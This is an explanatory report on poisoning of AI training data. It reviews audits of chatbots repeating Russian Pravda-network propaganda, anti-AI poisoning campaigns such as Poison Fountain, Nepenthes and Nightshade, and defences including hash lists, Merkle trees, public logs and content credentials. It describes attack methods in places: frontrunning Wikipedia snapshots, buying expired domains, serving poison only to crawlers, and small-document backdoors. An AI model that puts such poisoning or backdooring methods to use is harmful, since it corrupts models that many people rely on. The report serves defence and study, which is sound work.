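In March 2025 NewsGuard published a test of ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the falsehoods in 33.5% of answers, identified them as disinformation in 48.2% and gave inconclusive replies in the rest. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a service that protects AI models from such propaganda.

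Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) got a much lower figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids*. In April 2025 they asked four chatbots 13 questions, repeating each from Britain and Switzerland, and collected 416 answers. Only 5% of the answers supported disinformation. Links to Pravda sites appeared in 8% (34 answers), and only four of those used the link to support a false claim. The team criticised NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions, for choosing obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and for counting some answers that had flagged a claim as disinformation.

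All 34 links appeared in answers to narrow questions that matched Pravda stories or came from NewsGuard's test. The 96 answers to three broader questions, about claims the press had widely debunked, contained none. Alyukov and colleagues concluded that data voids, topics on which reliable sources have published little, explained the links better than grooming did.

The two explanations are less opposed than the team suggests. A propagandist trying to influence chatbots would do well to write about topics that nobody else covers, and Riddle argues that the two sets of findings are compatible. Lawfare similarly attributes some failures to deliberate grooming and others to falsehoods that had spread widely before any chatbot picked them up. Three questions are also too few to show how chatbots treat well-covered topics.

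A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), has since tested this using 18,263 answers collected from four AI assistants during that year's Latvian parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8% of English and 4.0% of Latvian answers. The Pravda network accounted for only 1% of these citations, and most went to overt Russian state media and institutions. The citations were most common on well-documented topics, so data voids cannot be the whole explanation. They did not increase before the election, and the researchers attributed them mainly to how assistants choose sources.

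Other audits have produced very different rates, largely because they asked different questions. Maristany de las Casas (2025), in *Talking points*, found Russian state-attributed sources in almost a fifth of answers. The think tank Demos tested five models on claims from a sanctioned Russian front organisation, and InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026) reports that about one in six answers supported or amplified them. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) puts the rate at about 70% for Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large, but GDI picked topics with little or no mainstream coverage, so the figure is a useful measure of the worst case rather than of what an ordinary user would see.

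None of these audits can establish that Pravda poisoned anyone's training data. A link in an answer usually means the chatbot found the page by searching. A false claim without a link could have come from training, but researchers would have to ask the question again with search turned off to find out.

### Has propaganda reached the training data?

The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council think tank, searched Common Crawl for the network's articles. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) reports finding about 40,000 pages from the network's English-language site by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier. The site publishes a sitemap, a directory that helps crawlers find its pages.

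DFRLab then tested Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large open model from Meta that had not been tuned for conversation, to see whether it had memorised propaganda. The researchers gave the model the opening of a known article and checked whether it continued with the original wording. The model reproduced a January 2023 article by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, almost word for word. The article, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times that year, promoted a false story about American biological laboratories in Ukraine. The model also reproduced a Chinese state television channel's press release that Glassbridge, a network of public relations firms, had distributed.

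This is good evidence that state propaganda can get into a trained model, but weaker evidence of poisoning. RT and the Chinese channel were trying to persuade people, and may not have been thinking of AI at all. A model that recites an article when prompted from its first sentence also may not repeat the article's claims to someone who asks about Ukraine. The test could not measure Pravda's influence because the model's training data ended in December 2023, before the network had published most of its articles.

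A model's failure to reproduce an article is weaker evidence about its training data than success would be. DFRLab could not get Meta's model to reproduce text from Reliable Russian News, part of a Russian influence operation called Doppelgänger, although Common Crawl had archived nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. DFRLab concluded that archiving does not guarantee that a model will learn a page. That is true, but models don't memorise all their training data, so Meta could have trained on those pages without leaving any wording for this test to recover.

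DFRLab also cites the 250-document backdoor experiment, but that number doesn't transfer easily to propaganda, because a backdoor's trigger almost never appears in clean text, while an article about Ukraine competes with a great many others on the subject. The comparison is more worrying for topics that few sources besides Pravda cover.

In *The Digital Poisoners*, Brandizzi reports much higher counts: almost 2 million documents from 306 "Pravda" domains in Common Crawl's 2024 data, and about 22,000 in the high-quality part of Nvidia's Nemotron corpus. These counts need more caution because the list of domains probably included many legitimate news sites. "Pravda" means "truth", and ordinary newspapers use the name too. Two thirds of the documents were in Ukrainian or Slovak, and the counts go back to 2013. Brandizzi classified only 2.68% of the documents as hardcore propaganda.

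Some developers have not waited for better evidence before blocking sites. *TildeOpen LLM* describes removing domains sanctioned under EU law, along with the Pravda network, from the model's training data. A developer who blocks every Pravda domain could still train on pages that quote the network, including Wikipedia articles that rely on it. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) counted 1,907 links to the network on 1,672 Wikipedia pages in 44 languages.

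### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began around the start of 2026, states its motive on its website. It calls machine intelligence a threat to the human species and says, "we want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems." According to Futurism, an insider told The Register that the campaign's members work for major US AI companies.

The campaign asks website owners to set up their servers to recognise AI crawlers and send them material from Poison Fountain's feed, which generates new text or code for every request. The text resembles technical documentation or news, and the code looks normal but contains mistakes.

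In *Anti-AI in the Wild*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) collected 2,000 responses from the feed and checked 322 of them by hand. They found false facts, misused programming tools or broken logic in 68% of the sample. One program had two branches swapped, so it recorded an empty value whenever there was data to save. A sports report described a game involving the Fort Worth Astros, a team that does not exist.

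They then ran the material through filters that maintainers have used to build public corpora. The filters used for StarCoder2, a code-writing model, accepted 93.6% of the poisoned code, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from GitHub. These filters checked the form of the code, not whether it worked. The result applies only if somebody puts the poisoned code in a public repository, because StarCoder2's developers did not collect code from web pages. Another anti-AI tool, Slopinator, already automates such uploads. Between 0.1% and 50.8% of the poisoned text passed, depending on whose filters the team used.

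Very little of the material seems to have reached Common Crawl. In the six crawls from January to June 2026, the researchers found 14 poisoned pages, all from the developer's own feed. They also checked one independent website that had joined the campaign, and Common Crawl had no record of it. Companies may have collected more with their private crawlers, but they do not publish what they fetch.

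Fourteen pages are unlikely to noticeably affect a large model. Even 250 might not, because the documents in the backdoor experiment were all designed to train the same response, while Poison Fountain's mistakes vary from page to page. Its pages probably act more like ordinary bad data, whose damage depends on its share of the corpus. Nobody involved in the study trained a model on them, so this is a prediction.

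The same researchers found one page from a different anti-AI tool, Nepenthes, in FineWeb, a finished public corpus. Nepenthes is a tarpit, a program that traps crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Common Crawl had captured 53 pages from its developer's own maze across four crawls in 2025. The researchers found the page, which was fluent nonsense, by searching the parts of FineWeb built from two of those crawls, more than 443 million documents. Its timestamp matched Common Crawl's record to the second. This shows that such material can get from a live website into a training corpus, though Nepenthes was built mainly to waste crawlers' time and bandwidth.

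The most visible success of anti-AI activists came through live search. In June 2026, an AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo included the false claim that President Trump had died of rabies caught from Vice President Vance. Dellinger's *DuckDuckGo, Unable to Resist the Pull of AI, Mistakenly Claims Trump Died* (2026) attributes the error partly to the AI muddling its sources and partly to a Reddit group that posts false stories for AI models to pick up. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) put the group's following at 46,000. The summary drew on live web content, so the incident is not evidence that any model had learned the story in training.

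### Nightshade and other artists' tools

Some artists alter their own pictures to interfere with AI training. Glaze, released by University of Chicago researchers in 2023, makes small changes to an image to try to stop a model from learning to imitate the artist's style. Nightshade, which the same group released in January 2024, alters a picture so that a model trained on it learns to connect a word with the wrong kind of image. If enough artists use it, the model should draw the wrong thing for anyone who types that word.

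Zhang, Jiang and colleagues report that, in tests by Nightshade's developers, fewer than 100 Nightshade images could corrupt the response of Stable Diffusion XL, an open image generator, to a particular prompt. People downloaded Nightshade 250,000 times in its first five days. Neither figure shows how many altered images model developers have trained on, or whether any released model has become worse as a result.

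Later research suggests that protections of this kind are fragile. *Anti-AI in the Wild* cites work in which they weakened after simple processing, such as enlarging the image, or after developers adapted their training to them. Some of that work concerned facial recognition, so it is only indirect evidence about Nightshade. Still, an artist cannot change the copies of a picture that others have already made, so a developer can wait for a better way to clean them.

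### Self-defence or sabotage?

Many people who use these tools see them as a way to enforce a refusal that AI companies would otherwise ignore. Site owners can use a robots.txt file to ask crawlers to stay away, but the file cannot stop them, and few artists can afford a copyright case. Altering their own pictures costs artists little and gives companies a reason to ask permission, since licensed pictures should be free of poison. In this view, someone who copies a work without consent has no right to complain about its quality. Some supporters of AI accept part of this argument. Among 14 posts criticising such tools in pro-AI groups on Reddit, *Anti-AI in the Wild* found none that opposed their use in principle, and two that said artists were free to use them.

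Critics object that poisoning harms more than the companies that scraped the data. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* warns of a "huge risk of collateral damage". People who use a poisoned model had no part in collecting its data. Small developers and academics may suffer more than the largest companies, because they depend more on public corpora and have fewer resources for cleaning them. In *AI poisoning*, Wilkowski (2026) responds to the suggestion that poisoning is civil disobedience by saying it is hard to regard such methods as resistance to the exploitation of creative work.

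These arguments apply better to some tools than to others. Glaze mainly protects the picture it alters. Nightshade is harder to defend as protection alone because it damages a model that other people use, though only if the developer takes the artist's picture. Poison Fountain aims to harm AI in general, and the Reddit group plants falsehoods that people may also read and believe.

It also matters whether a crawler could have avoided the poison. A publisher could forbid crawlers in robots.txt and serve poison only to those that came anyway. Poison Fountain's own feed returns generated material even when a crawler requests its robots.txt file, so the crawler gets no warning. The Nepenthes site leaves its maze open to crawlers by default. Common Crawl, which obeys robots.txt, collected pages from both, so these two sites also reach compliant crawlers, despite the claim that such tools affect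 only those that ignore the rules.

### Why are there so few confirmed cases?

Attackers may seldom try to poison public data. *Anti-AI in the Wild* identified 3,312 Reddit posts about taking action against AI, and only 151 concerned data poisoning, not counting most of those about Nightshade. But public posts can't show how common secret attacks are, because someone planting a backdoor for theft or espionage, unlike a protester, would avoid publicity.

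Many attempts probably fail before training begins, as most planted comments did when Graf and colleagues simulated the process. Glassbridge's ordinary articles failed because its websites load their text with a program that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's crawler doesn't run such programs, so it archived empty pages. Of eight websites that Reddit users had identified as serving poison or tarpit pages, five had left none of it in Common Crawl. One blocked AI crawlers altogether.

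Successful attacks may also go unnoticed. Outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, and they don't know which trigger to test. The text-completion test that DFRLab used works poorly on models tuned for conversation, which are the ones most people use. Suppose *N* attacks succeed and investigators have a probability *d* of discovering each one. If the discoveries are independent, the chance that they find none is

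(1 − *d*)ᴺ

If there were 100 successful attacks and each had a 1% chance of being discovered, the chance that none would be discovered is about 37%. If each had a 10% chance, it falls to about 0.003%. These values are only illustrations, but they show that a lack of confirmed cases is reassuring only if somebody is looking for attacks and has a reasonable chance of finding them.

Researchers could measure how often planted text survives by publishing harmless pages containing unique phrases on ordinary websites, then asking developers whether the phrases reached their training data. If most did not, failed attacks would be a good explanation for the shortage of known cases. If many did, the shortage would have to come from a lack of attackers or a lack of detection.

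Developers could also search their private corpora for material from known campaigns and publish the results, including searches that found nothing. That would give a minimum number of attempts that reached the corpora, though it would miss campaigns nobody had identified. To measure whether Pravda's articles had any effect, a developer could train two otherwise identical models, one with the articles and one without, and compare their answers with live search turned off. The developer would need to repeat the training a few times to separate the effect from chance. A difference would be much stronger evidence of poisoning than any number of links to Pravda in a chatbot's answers.

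## Which checks show that data changed after it was recorded?

Hashes can show that data has changed since it was recorded, and computing them takes little compute even for a corpus of a billion documents. Keeping the recorded hashes where an attacker can't replace them is harder, as is deciding what to do with the many files that have changed for harmless reasons.

### Hash lists and signed manifests

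The simplest check is to compare each item's SHA-256 hash with a published list of hashes for the whole corpus. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so a list for the 2.16 billion pages in Common Crawl's October 2026 crawl would take about 69 gigabytes. That is 0.017% of the crawl's roughly 408 terabytes of uncompressed content.

A hash can reveal changes only to the data it covers. LAION-5B came with hashes of each image's web address and caption, but Carlini and colleagues point out that these did not cover the image itself, so an attacker could replace the image without causing a mismatch. If the hash covered only the image, an attacker who could edit the list of addresses and captions could change a caption without being detected. *Poisoned Acoustics* (2026), which deals with models trained on sound recordings, avoids both gaps by hashing each sample's identifier, label and files together.

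A hash check can also miss a change if it uses MD5 or SHA-1, two older functions for which people can now construct two different files with the same hash. An attacker who makes both files can publish the harmless one, wait for a maintainer to record its hash, and then swap in the other. This method doesn't let an attacker match the hash of somebody else's picture, which is a much harder problem.

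A hash list is useful only if it is genuine. To let developers check this, the maintainer can sign a manifest, which lists every file in a release with its hash. The developer checks the signature first and then the files. An attacker who breaks into the download server then can't replace both a file and its hash undetected without also stealing the maintainer's private key. Because the manifest is complete, it also lets the developer detect missing and added files. An attacker could still serve an old release with its genuine signature, perhaps one containing poison that the maintainer has since removed, so the developer also needs to know which release is current.

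*Poisoned Acoustics* proposes that the program at each stage of processing sign its output before the next one uses it. The training program stops if the data does not match its signature. For a web corpus, these signatures would show which filtering step had introduced a change.

### Merkle trees

A Merkle tree reduces the whole hash list to a single hash. Suppose a corpus has four documents with hashes *h*₁ to *h*₄. The maintainer joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash is left:

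*a* = *H*(*h*₁ ‖ *h*₂)

*b* = *H*(*h*₃ ‖ *h*₄)

root = *H*(*a* ‖ *b*)

The symbol ‖ means that one hash follows the other. If anyone changes a document, its hash changes, and so does every hash above it, including the root. The maintainer has to sign and publish only the 32-byte root.

To prove that the third document belongs to the corpus, the maintainer supplies *h*₄ and *a*. The developer hashes the document to get *h*₃, combines it with *h*₄ to get *b*, combines *a* with *b*, and compares the result with the published root. As *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) explains, a proof for a corpus of *n* documents needs about log₂ *n* hashes. One billion is slightly less than 2³⁰, so a proof takes

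30 × 32 bytes = 960 bytes

An investigator could use such a proof to show that a poisoned page was in a published corpus, without downloading the other documents or the 32-gigabyte list. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* also describes adding a secret random number before hashing, which would let a developer commit to the contents of a private corpus without letting outsiders test guesses about them.

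A tree is less useful to a developer who downloads the whole corpus. They can rebuild the root from the documents, but a mismatch shows only that something differs. To find a single altered document, they can compare their tree with the maintainer's from the top down, following the branch that differs, which takes about 30 steps.

If the corpus is a list of web addresses, the rebuilt root will almost never match, because some sites will have changed or disappeared. The developer could check each item with its own proof, but a billion proofs would take 960 gigabytes, 30 times as much as the plain list. Merkle trees are therefore most useful for corpora that maintainers distribute as copies.

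### Public logs and timestamps

A dishonest maintainer, or someone who has stolen the maintainer's key, could sign two roots and give different corpora to different developers, and each developer's checks would pass. Carlini and colleagues suggest preventing this with a public log modelled on Certificate Transparency, which records the certificates that websites use to prove their identity. Anyone could then see every release signed in the maintainer's name, including any that the maintainer had not made.

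The log is append-only, and its Merkle tree provides two kinds of proof. An inclusion proof shows that the log contains a given entry, and a consistency proof shows that today's log still contains everything in yesterday's. These proofs are small. *Right to History* (2026) cites work by Crosby and Wallach in which a log of 80 million events needed only 3 kilobytes of proof. A log of corpora would be much shorter, since it would need only one entry per release.

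The operator could still show different logs to different people, so outsiders have to keep copies of the log's roots and compare them. *Verifiable Manifest Signing and Transparency Enforcement for Secure MCP-Based LLM Pipelines* (2026) proposes a log for the tools that language models use, and its guarantee likewise holds only if the roots are preserved and exported outside the system.

A blockchain can hold the roots instead. *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines* (2026) uses one as a public notary for records of training. Each block includes the hash of the block before it, so changing an old entry would leave a trace. Only the root goes on the blockchain. The records are stored elsewhere, and if someone deletes them, they can't be recovered from the root.

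A trusted timestamp proves that a hash existed by a certain time. Traditionally, a timestamping service signs the hash together with the date. OpenTimestamps, a free service, records hashes through the Bitcoin blockchain, so users don't have to trust one company's clock. In Wikimedia's *SHA-256 digest for wiki dumps*, a volunteer describes a project to timestamp Wikipedia snapshots this way.

A timestamp shows only that data existed by a certain date. A snapshot stamped on 3 June can't have been fabricated in July, but its text could be years old, and a poisoner can timestamp a file too. Timestamps are most useful after somebody has discovered an attack. If an attacker bought a domain in March, a copy of its content stamped in February must predate the purchase.

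### When harmless changes break the hash

When Carlini and colleagues re-examined a collection of 3.3 million images, 1.8 million had changed, and strict hash checking would have discarded them all. They estimated that an attacker with $1,000 could have bought control of at least 0.08% of the collection, or about 2,600 images. Strict checking would therefore have discarded roughly 700 changed images for every one that such an attacker could have replaced. LAION-400M's maintainers made their hashes optional, and the researchers explain that many people prefer a more accurate model to a more secure one.

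Images in LAION-400M also seemed to change quickly. The team no longer had the original files, so they compared numerical summaries of the images produced by an image-recognition model. By April 2022, five months after the release they used as a baseline, 175 million of the 408 million images differed noticeably from the originals, and by August 183 million did. The small rise between the team's two downloads suggests that part of the initial difference came from how they and LAION processed the images, not from changes on the websites.

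Software calculates a perceptual hash from a picture's visible features, so harmless changes such as resizing usually leave the hash the same or similar. The maintainers of COYO-700M supply perceptual hashes. But an attacker can adjust a poisoned image until its hash matches the original's, and Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent their attacks.

That conclusion may be too pessimistic. In their main experiment, the researchers replaced 1,000 pictures with copies of an unrelated one, and a perceptual hash would have caught most of those replacements. Evading the hash takes more skill than buying a domain, and the researchers assumed a relatively unskilled attacker. They also don't report testing whether pictures adjusted to fool the hash would still poison a model. But once someone writes a program to adjust the pictures, unskilled attackers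 can use it too.

A mismatch is more useful as a reason to investigate than as a reason to reject data. To look for past attacks, the team searched for domains that had both served changed images and acquired a new owner since the dataset's release. They compared visible content for domains hosting more than ten images in the 3.3-million-image collection and found one such domain, which a speculator had bought and was using to serve advertisements. Exact hashes flagged two more, but their registrations had lapsed and the owners were the same. The team also examined a few thousand LAION-400M domains and found nothing malicious. This method reduces a huge number of mismatches to a few that a person can examine, but it misses attackers who break into a site without buying it.

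Text has a similar problem, since a new advertisement or menu item changes the hash of the whole page. A maintainer can hash only the extracted text, or hash each paragraph separately. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) notes that even a minor change of wording produces a different hash when the meaning is the same. With paragraph hashes, the developer loses only the edited paragraph instead of the whole page. But an attacker can add a new paragraph without changing the old ones, so the developer has to discard every paragraph that has no matching hash. Developers who receive a copy of the corpus avoid mismatches caused by later edits, because they check the copy instead of the live page.

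### Giving editors time to act

Hashes cannot expose frontrunning, so the defence is to lengthen the time a bad edit must survive to get into the snapshot. Carlini and colleagues propose two ways to do this for Wikipedia.

The first is to copy articles in random order over a longer period, so that an attacker can't predict when a particular article's turn will come. If the copying takes *T* hours and editors take Δ hours on average to reverse a bad edit, the share of articles protected is

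1 − Δ/*T*

The researchers put Δ at 2.5 hours for English Wikipedia, so spreading the copying over 24 hours would protect about 90% of articles. The remaining 10% is not directly comparable with their estimate that well-timed edits could poison 6.5% of articles under the existing system, because that estimate is conservative. A fairer comparison is with an attacker who could time an edit to within five minutes of the copying, and who would succeed about half the time under the existing system. The 90% figure holds only if the attacker doesn't use extra accounts to repeat the edit each time somebody reverses it.

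The other defence is to delay releasing the snapshot so that corrections can be applied first. Only corrections from trusted moderators should be applied, or an attacker could use the delay to delete good material. About half of reversals happen within five minutes and 90% within a day, so a one-day delay would cut the surviving vandalism to about a fifth. This seems the better defence because it works even if the attacker knows the timetable, and a one-day delay matters little when people will use the snapshot for months.

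Both figures cover only edits that somebody eventually reverses. Attackers can choose neglected articles or languages with few moderators, or make changes so subtle that human readers accept them.

Wikipedia publishes the time of every edit, so a developer can check what happened to each article after the snapshot and drop any version that editors soon reversed. The developer can do this without waiting for Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, to adopt a delay.

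Wikimedia is now replacing the snapshots that Carlini and colleagues studied. The new exports draw on a daily updated table of every page's current version. This could make it harder to predict when an individual article will be copied, or it could give attackers a single deadline for the whole encyclopedia. No published work seems to have tested either possibility. While planning a related table of page histories, Wikimedia's engineers warned that the stream of edits feeding it could miss events, and they proposed a process to repair the gaps. If the stream missed the reversal of a bad edit, the bad version might remain until the repair.

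### Pages that change with the visitor

A website can send one page to a crawler and another to a human reader. The server receives the network address of the computer making the request and a user agent, the label a program uses to identify itself. The image downloader img2dataset used the label of a Firefox version from February 2020, which helped Carlini and colleagues recognise its requests to the expired domains they had bought. An attacker who owned those domains could have sent poisoned images in response to requests with that label and the original images to everyone else.

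To check whether a website sends different content to different visitors, a maintainer can fetch the same address from several networks, with different user-agent labels, and compare the results. Carlini and colleagues also compared results from different locations when they looked for expired domains. They counted a domain as expired only if every lookup from two distant data centres failed in both May and August 2022. They list as a weakness of web datasets the assumption that a website sends everyone the same content, but they did not measure how often it is false.

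A maintainer could start by fetching one page per site twice, since fetching every page twice would double the size of a crawl. Common Crawl's August 2026 crawl included 40.2 million hosts, and one extra fetch for each would add about 2% to a crawl of two billion pages. This would catch sites that serve crawlers different content on every page, but it would usually miss a site with only a few poisoned pages.

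Most differences will be innocent, because sites vary their advertisements, language and prices by location, and many block anything that looks automated. Comparing the extracted text will avoid some false alarms. The extra requests must come from networks that the attacker doesn't associate with crawlers, or they could all receive the same poisoned content. But an open crawler that disguises itself as an ordinary browser makes it harder for publishers to refuse crawling.

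### Who checks by default?

Beaumont's *img2dataset* (2021) computes and saves a SHA-256 hash of every image it downloads, but compares it with a published hash only if the user asks. The comparison adds little computing time because the program has already calculated the hash. The documentation recommends the comparison to users who want to be "extra safe", but warns that some of the rejected images will still be good. Its example command uses MD5. The program also shrinks images by default before storing them, so a developer can't recompute the original hash from the stored picture, but can still compare the saved hash with the maintainer's list later.

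PubFig and FaceScrub, two smaller collections of face images, included hashes but had no official downloader. Carlini and colleagues examined the six most popular download scripts for each collection and found that only one per collection checked the hashes. The FaceScrub script did so automatically, while PubFig users had to run a separate program.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts many public models and datasets, provides a software library for loading datasets. Its *Builder classes* page states that the library doesn't check downloaded files by default, to avoid slowdowns. Users can request full checks. The company's *Command Line Interface (CLI)* page describes a separate command that compares local files with the checksums (hashes used to check files) on its site. The command reports an error if a file differs, but by default only warns about missing or extra files.

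Comparing a download with the hosting site's checksums would catch a damaged file, but not a malicious update by someone who had taken over the maintainer's account, since the checksums would change along with the files. A developer can guard against this by recording the commit hash of the version they reviewed and using it to request that version. The hash is an identifier calculated from the contents and history of the dataset's repository. A version name such as "v1.0" is less reliable because whoever controls the account can delete it and reuse it for different files.

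Wikimedia's new exports come with a file of SHA-256 hashes. Wikimedia's *Implement the data layout, UI, and documentation for the XML file export* (2025) explains that the system writes this file only after an export succeeds, so its presence also shows that the export is complete. Users have to check the hashes themselves, which takes one standard command. The older dumps had only MD5 and SHA-1 hashes, and Wikimedia now marks them as deprecated. According to Wikimedia's 2023 survey of community requests, some other files on its download site had no checksums at all.

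Common Crawl stores digests inside its archive files, and free tools can check them. In *Combine individual downloaded warc.gz files?*, Boxman (2024) describes merging millions of small archive files into larger ones, then finding some invalid digests with two of these tools. The merging probably caused these errors by accident. The check is weaker against an attacker, who could alter a page in a stored file and replace the digest beside it.

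A hash kept elsewhere would fix that weakness. In December 2024 Constellation Network (2024), a blockchain company, announced the launch of a blockchain for validating Common Crawl's archives and said that developers could start using verified historical crawls. The two organisations planned to make validation part of each standard release. In April 2025 Common Crawl (2025) still described publishing its checksums on the blockchain as a goal, which it expected to meet later that year. It does not appear to have announced since then that it has done so. An independent set of hashes would be more useful now that people can download the same crawl from more than one place. Daft's *Common Crawl*, a guide for users of a data-processing tool, notes that crawls from 2026 onwards are also available from an official Hugging Face store.

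Permanent archives can also conflict with publishers' requests to remove pages. PPC Land's *Common Crawl defends archive practices amid deletion claims* reports that Common Crawl says it can't edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. A Merkle tree over individual pages would ease this conflict, because the maintainer could delete a page but keep its hash, and the proofs for all other pages would remain valid.

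### Attacks that these checks miss

A hash of the corpus doesn't show which data the model was trained on, because a developer can verify one corpus and then train on something else, either deliberately or because an attacker changed the files after the check. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* acknowledges that its training ledger protects the integrity of the records but doesn't prove that training happened as recorded. Researchers are working on stronger evidence. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes secure hardware that releases data only to approved software, and methods for proving that every training step used only data from a corpus the developer had committed to in advance.

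The program that performs the check could be malicious. An altered downloader might falsely report that every hash matched, or add files of its own. Carlini and colleagues suggest a public log of software releases, so that an attacker who gave selected users a special version would leave a record.

If a maintainer plants poison before computing the hashes, or an intruder alters the maintainer's files at that stage, the corpus will pass every check. A public log would guarantee that all developers received the same poisoned corpus, which might help investigators later but would not warn anyone beforehand.

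The largest remaining gap is poison that was already on the page when the crawler first arrived. Repeated fetching won't reveal it either if the site sends everyone the same page. As a partial remedy, Carlini and colleagues mention accepting a captioned image only if it appears on many websites. An attacker would then have to control many sites, but cheap domains make that possible, and the rule would also discard any image that only one honest site had published.

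## What can records of origin prove about a web page?

A record of origin can show who published a page, when, and which software has handled it since, but not that the page is safe to train on. The record can still help against poison that was on the page from the start, because a maintainer who knows the source can decide how much of its material to accept.

### How a content credential works

The most developed system for single files is the content credential, a signed record of how a picture, recording or document was made and edited. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group that includes Adobe, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and the BBC, writes the standard (C2PA, 2026).

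The camera first records statements about the picture, called assertions, which include details of the camera, a thumbnail and a hash of the image. It lists the assertions in a claim, signs the claim with a private key and embeds the whole bundle, called a manifest, in the image file. If someone later crops the picture with software that supports the standard, the software adds a second manifest and keeps the first.

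To verify the picture, a program called a validator checks the signature, confirms that the signer's certificate comes from an authority on C2PA's trust list, and hashes the image again to check for changes. The standard lets signers leave some parts of a file unprotected so that people can remove sensitive details later. In *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media*, Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues (2026) changed the location recorded in a photograph from Google's Pixel 10 Pro, and a validator displayed the false location without detecting the change.

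A picture's record of origin is signed by the camera or editing program, not by the photographer or newspaper. IPTC (2026), the news industry's technical standards body, recommends that publishers add a second signature using their own certificate, which costs from hundreds to low thousands of dollars or euros a year. A maintainer who wants to judge sources needs this second signature, because the first may show only that the picture came from Photoshop.

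A further problem for training data is that the hash does not cover the caption, which maintainers usually take from the surrounding web page, so an attacker could put a false caption under an honestly signed photograph. Publishers can include a caption in their signed metadata, but this helps only if the maintainer uses that caption instead of the one on the page.

Credentials for text are newer and more awkward. Encypher's *Reference implementation for embedding C2PA manifests in text using Unicode variation selectors* lets a publisher put the credential in the header of a web page's code, in a comment inside a structured file, or in a string of invisible characters at the end of the text. Text extraction normally discards the header, so a maintainer would have to check the credential before extracting the text. The invisible characters survive copying and pasting, but Constable and Hadley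 (2026), in *Embedded Metadata in “Plain” Text*, object that this use of them breaks the rules of Unicode, the standard that defines characters for computers. A cleaning program would either delete the credential along with other odd characters or leave it in the training text.

### When a site strips the credential

Many websites and delivery networks remove metadata when they resize or re-encode a picture. LinkedIn displays an icon on pictures that have valid credentials, but according to IPTC, it strips the credential from the copy it displays. A crawler that saves that copy therefore gets an unsigned picture. An attacker can remove a credential just as easily.

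C2PA's partial remedy is to keep another copy of the manifest in an online database. A validator can find it through an invisible watermark in the picture or a perceptual hash. Both can survive cropping and screenshots, but they sometimes miss a match or report a false one. A maintainer would also have to query several companies' databases, because most watermarking systems are proprietary.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) treats a credential as evidence when it is present but draws no conclusion from a missing one. IPTC hopes that people will eventually treat a missing credential as a warning. But *From Forensics to Ecosystems* (2026) points out that this would work only if all content, synthetic or not, had credentials and websites reliably preserved them.

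C2PA credentials are still rare on news photographs. On 1 November 2026, IPTC sampled the main photographs of recent articles from 477 news publishers in 122 countries. Its *Metawatch* (2026) reports credentials on 0.54% of the 7,350 images, or about 40, a sixfold increase from 0.09% in May. The sample can't show whether the other publishers stripped credentials or never had any.

IPTC's *C2PA content credentials* (2026) describes an earlier run, in July, that found only 15 signed images. OpenAI had signed six of them, and four were on IPTC's own website. One image had changed after it was signed, and another had an expired certificate. OpenAI signs the pictures its models generate, so a signed image in this sample was at least as likely to be AI-generated as to be a news photograph.

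Ordinary unsigned metadata, such as the photographer's name, is also becoming rarer. According to IPTC's *About Metawatch* (2026), 89.3% of news images had no embedded metadata in September 2026, compared with 80% in a 2018 study by the company IMATAG. However, France Télévisions signs its daily news videos, and IPTC (2026) reports that a Japanese broadcaster has used C2PA in production for a year. These examples all concern images and video, but language models learn mostly from text.

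### Signed web pages

A crawler that fetches a page over HTTPS, the secure form of the web's basic protocol, can check that it has reached the right site, but it can't prove to anyone else what the site sent. The crawler and the site share the keys that protect the connection, so the crawler's operator could have invented the page afterwards. A developer who gets the page from Common Crawl therefore has to trust that Common Crawl recorded it accurately.

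If the site signed the page itself, a developer could check the signature years later without trusting the archive. Google Chrome introduced a format for this, called signed exchanges, in 2019. *Intent to Ship* explains that a browser could treat a signed page as coming from the original site even if another server had delivered it. The main attraction was speed, because Google Search could load a page before the user clicked on it.

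The format never became a general record of the web. Can I use's *Signed HTTP Exchanges (SXG)* lists no support in Firefox, whose developer, Mozilla, considered the format harmful. According to Chrome for Developers' *How to measure and optimize signed exchanges*, most publishers who used the format relied on an automatic service from Cloudflare, which delivers web pages for other sites. Cloudflare disabled that service in October 2025, and Cloudflare (2026) announced the end of support in June.

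Chrome's developers have since approved another kind of signature, meant to let websites check the components they depend on (Chromestatus, *Intent to Ship*, 2025). A server signs a file, such as a script, and the site that uses the file tells the browser which key to expect. A crawler could save these signatures, but they would mostly cover scripts, not articles.

Even if every site signed its pages, someone who bought an expired domain could get a new certificate and sign poisoned pages with it. Signatures would still expose changes made to a publisher's text by an archive or by someone who had broken into one.

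### Wikipedia's edit history

Wikipedia offers detailed provenance without signatures. Every article has a public history that lists each saved version with its time and the editor's account name, or a substitute identifier if the editor has no account. Anyone can compare two versions and find the edit that introduced a sentence. Each account also has a page that lists all its edits.

An investigator who finds a false sentence in a snapshot can identify the edit that added it, look up the account responsible, and check whether the same account changed other articles shortly before earlier snapshots. A credential on a single file doesn't show what else its author has done.

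Wikipedia also uses track records to decide what an editor may do. On the English edition, a new account generally can't edit articles under "semi-protection" until it is four days old and has made ten edits. This stops casual vandals but not someone willing to wait a few days.

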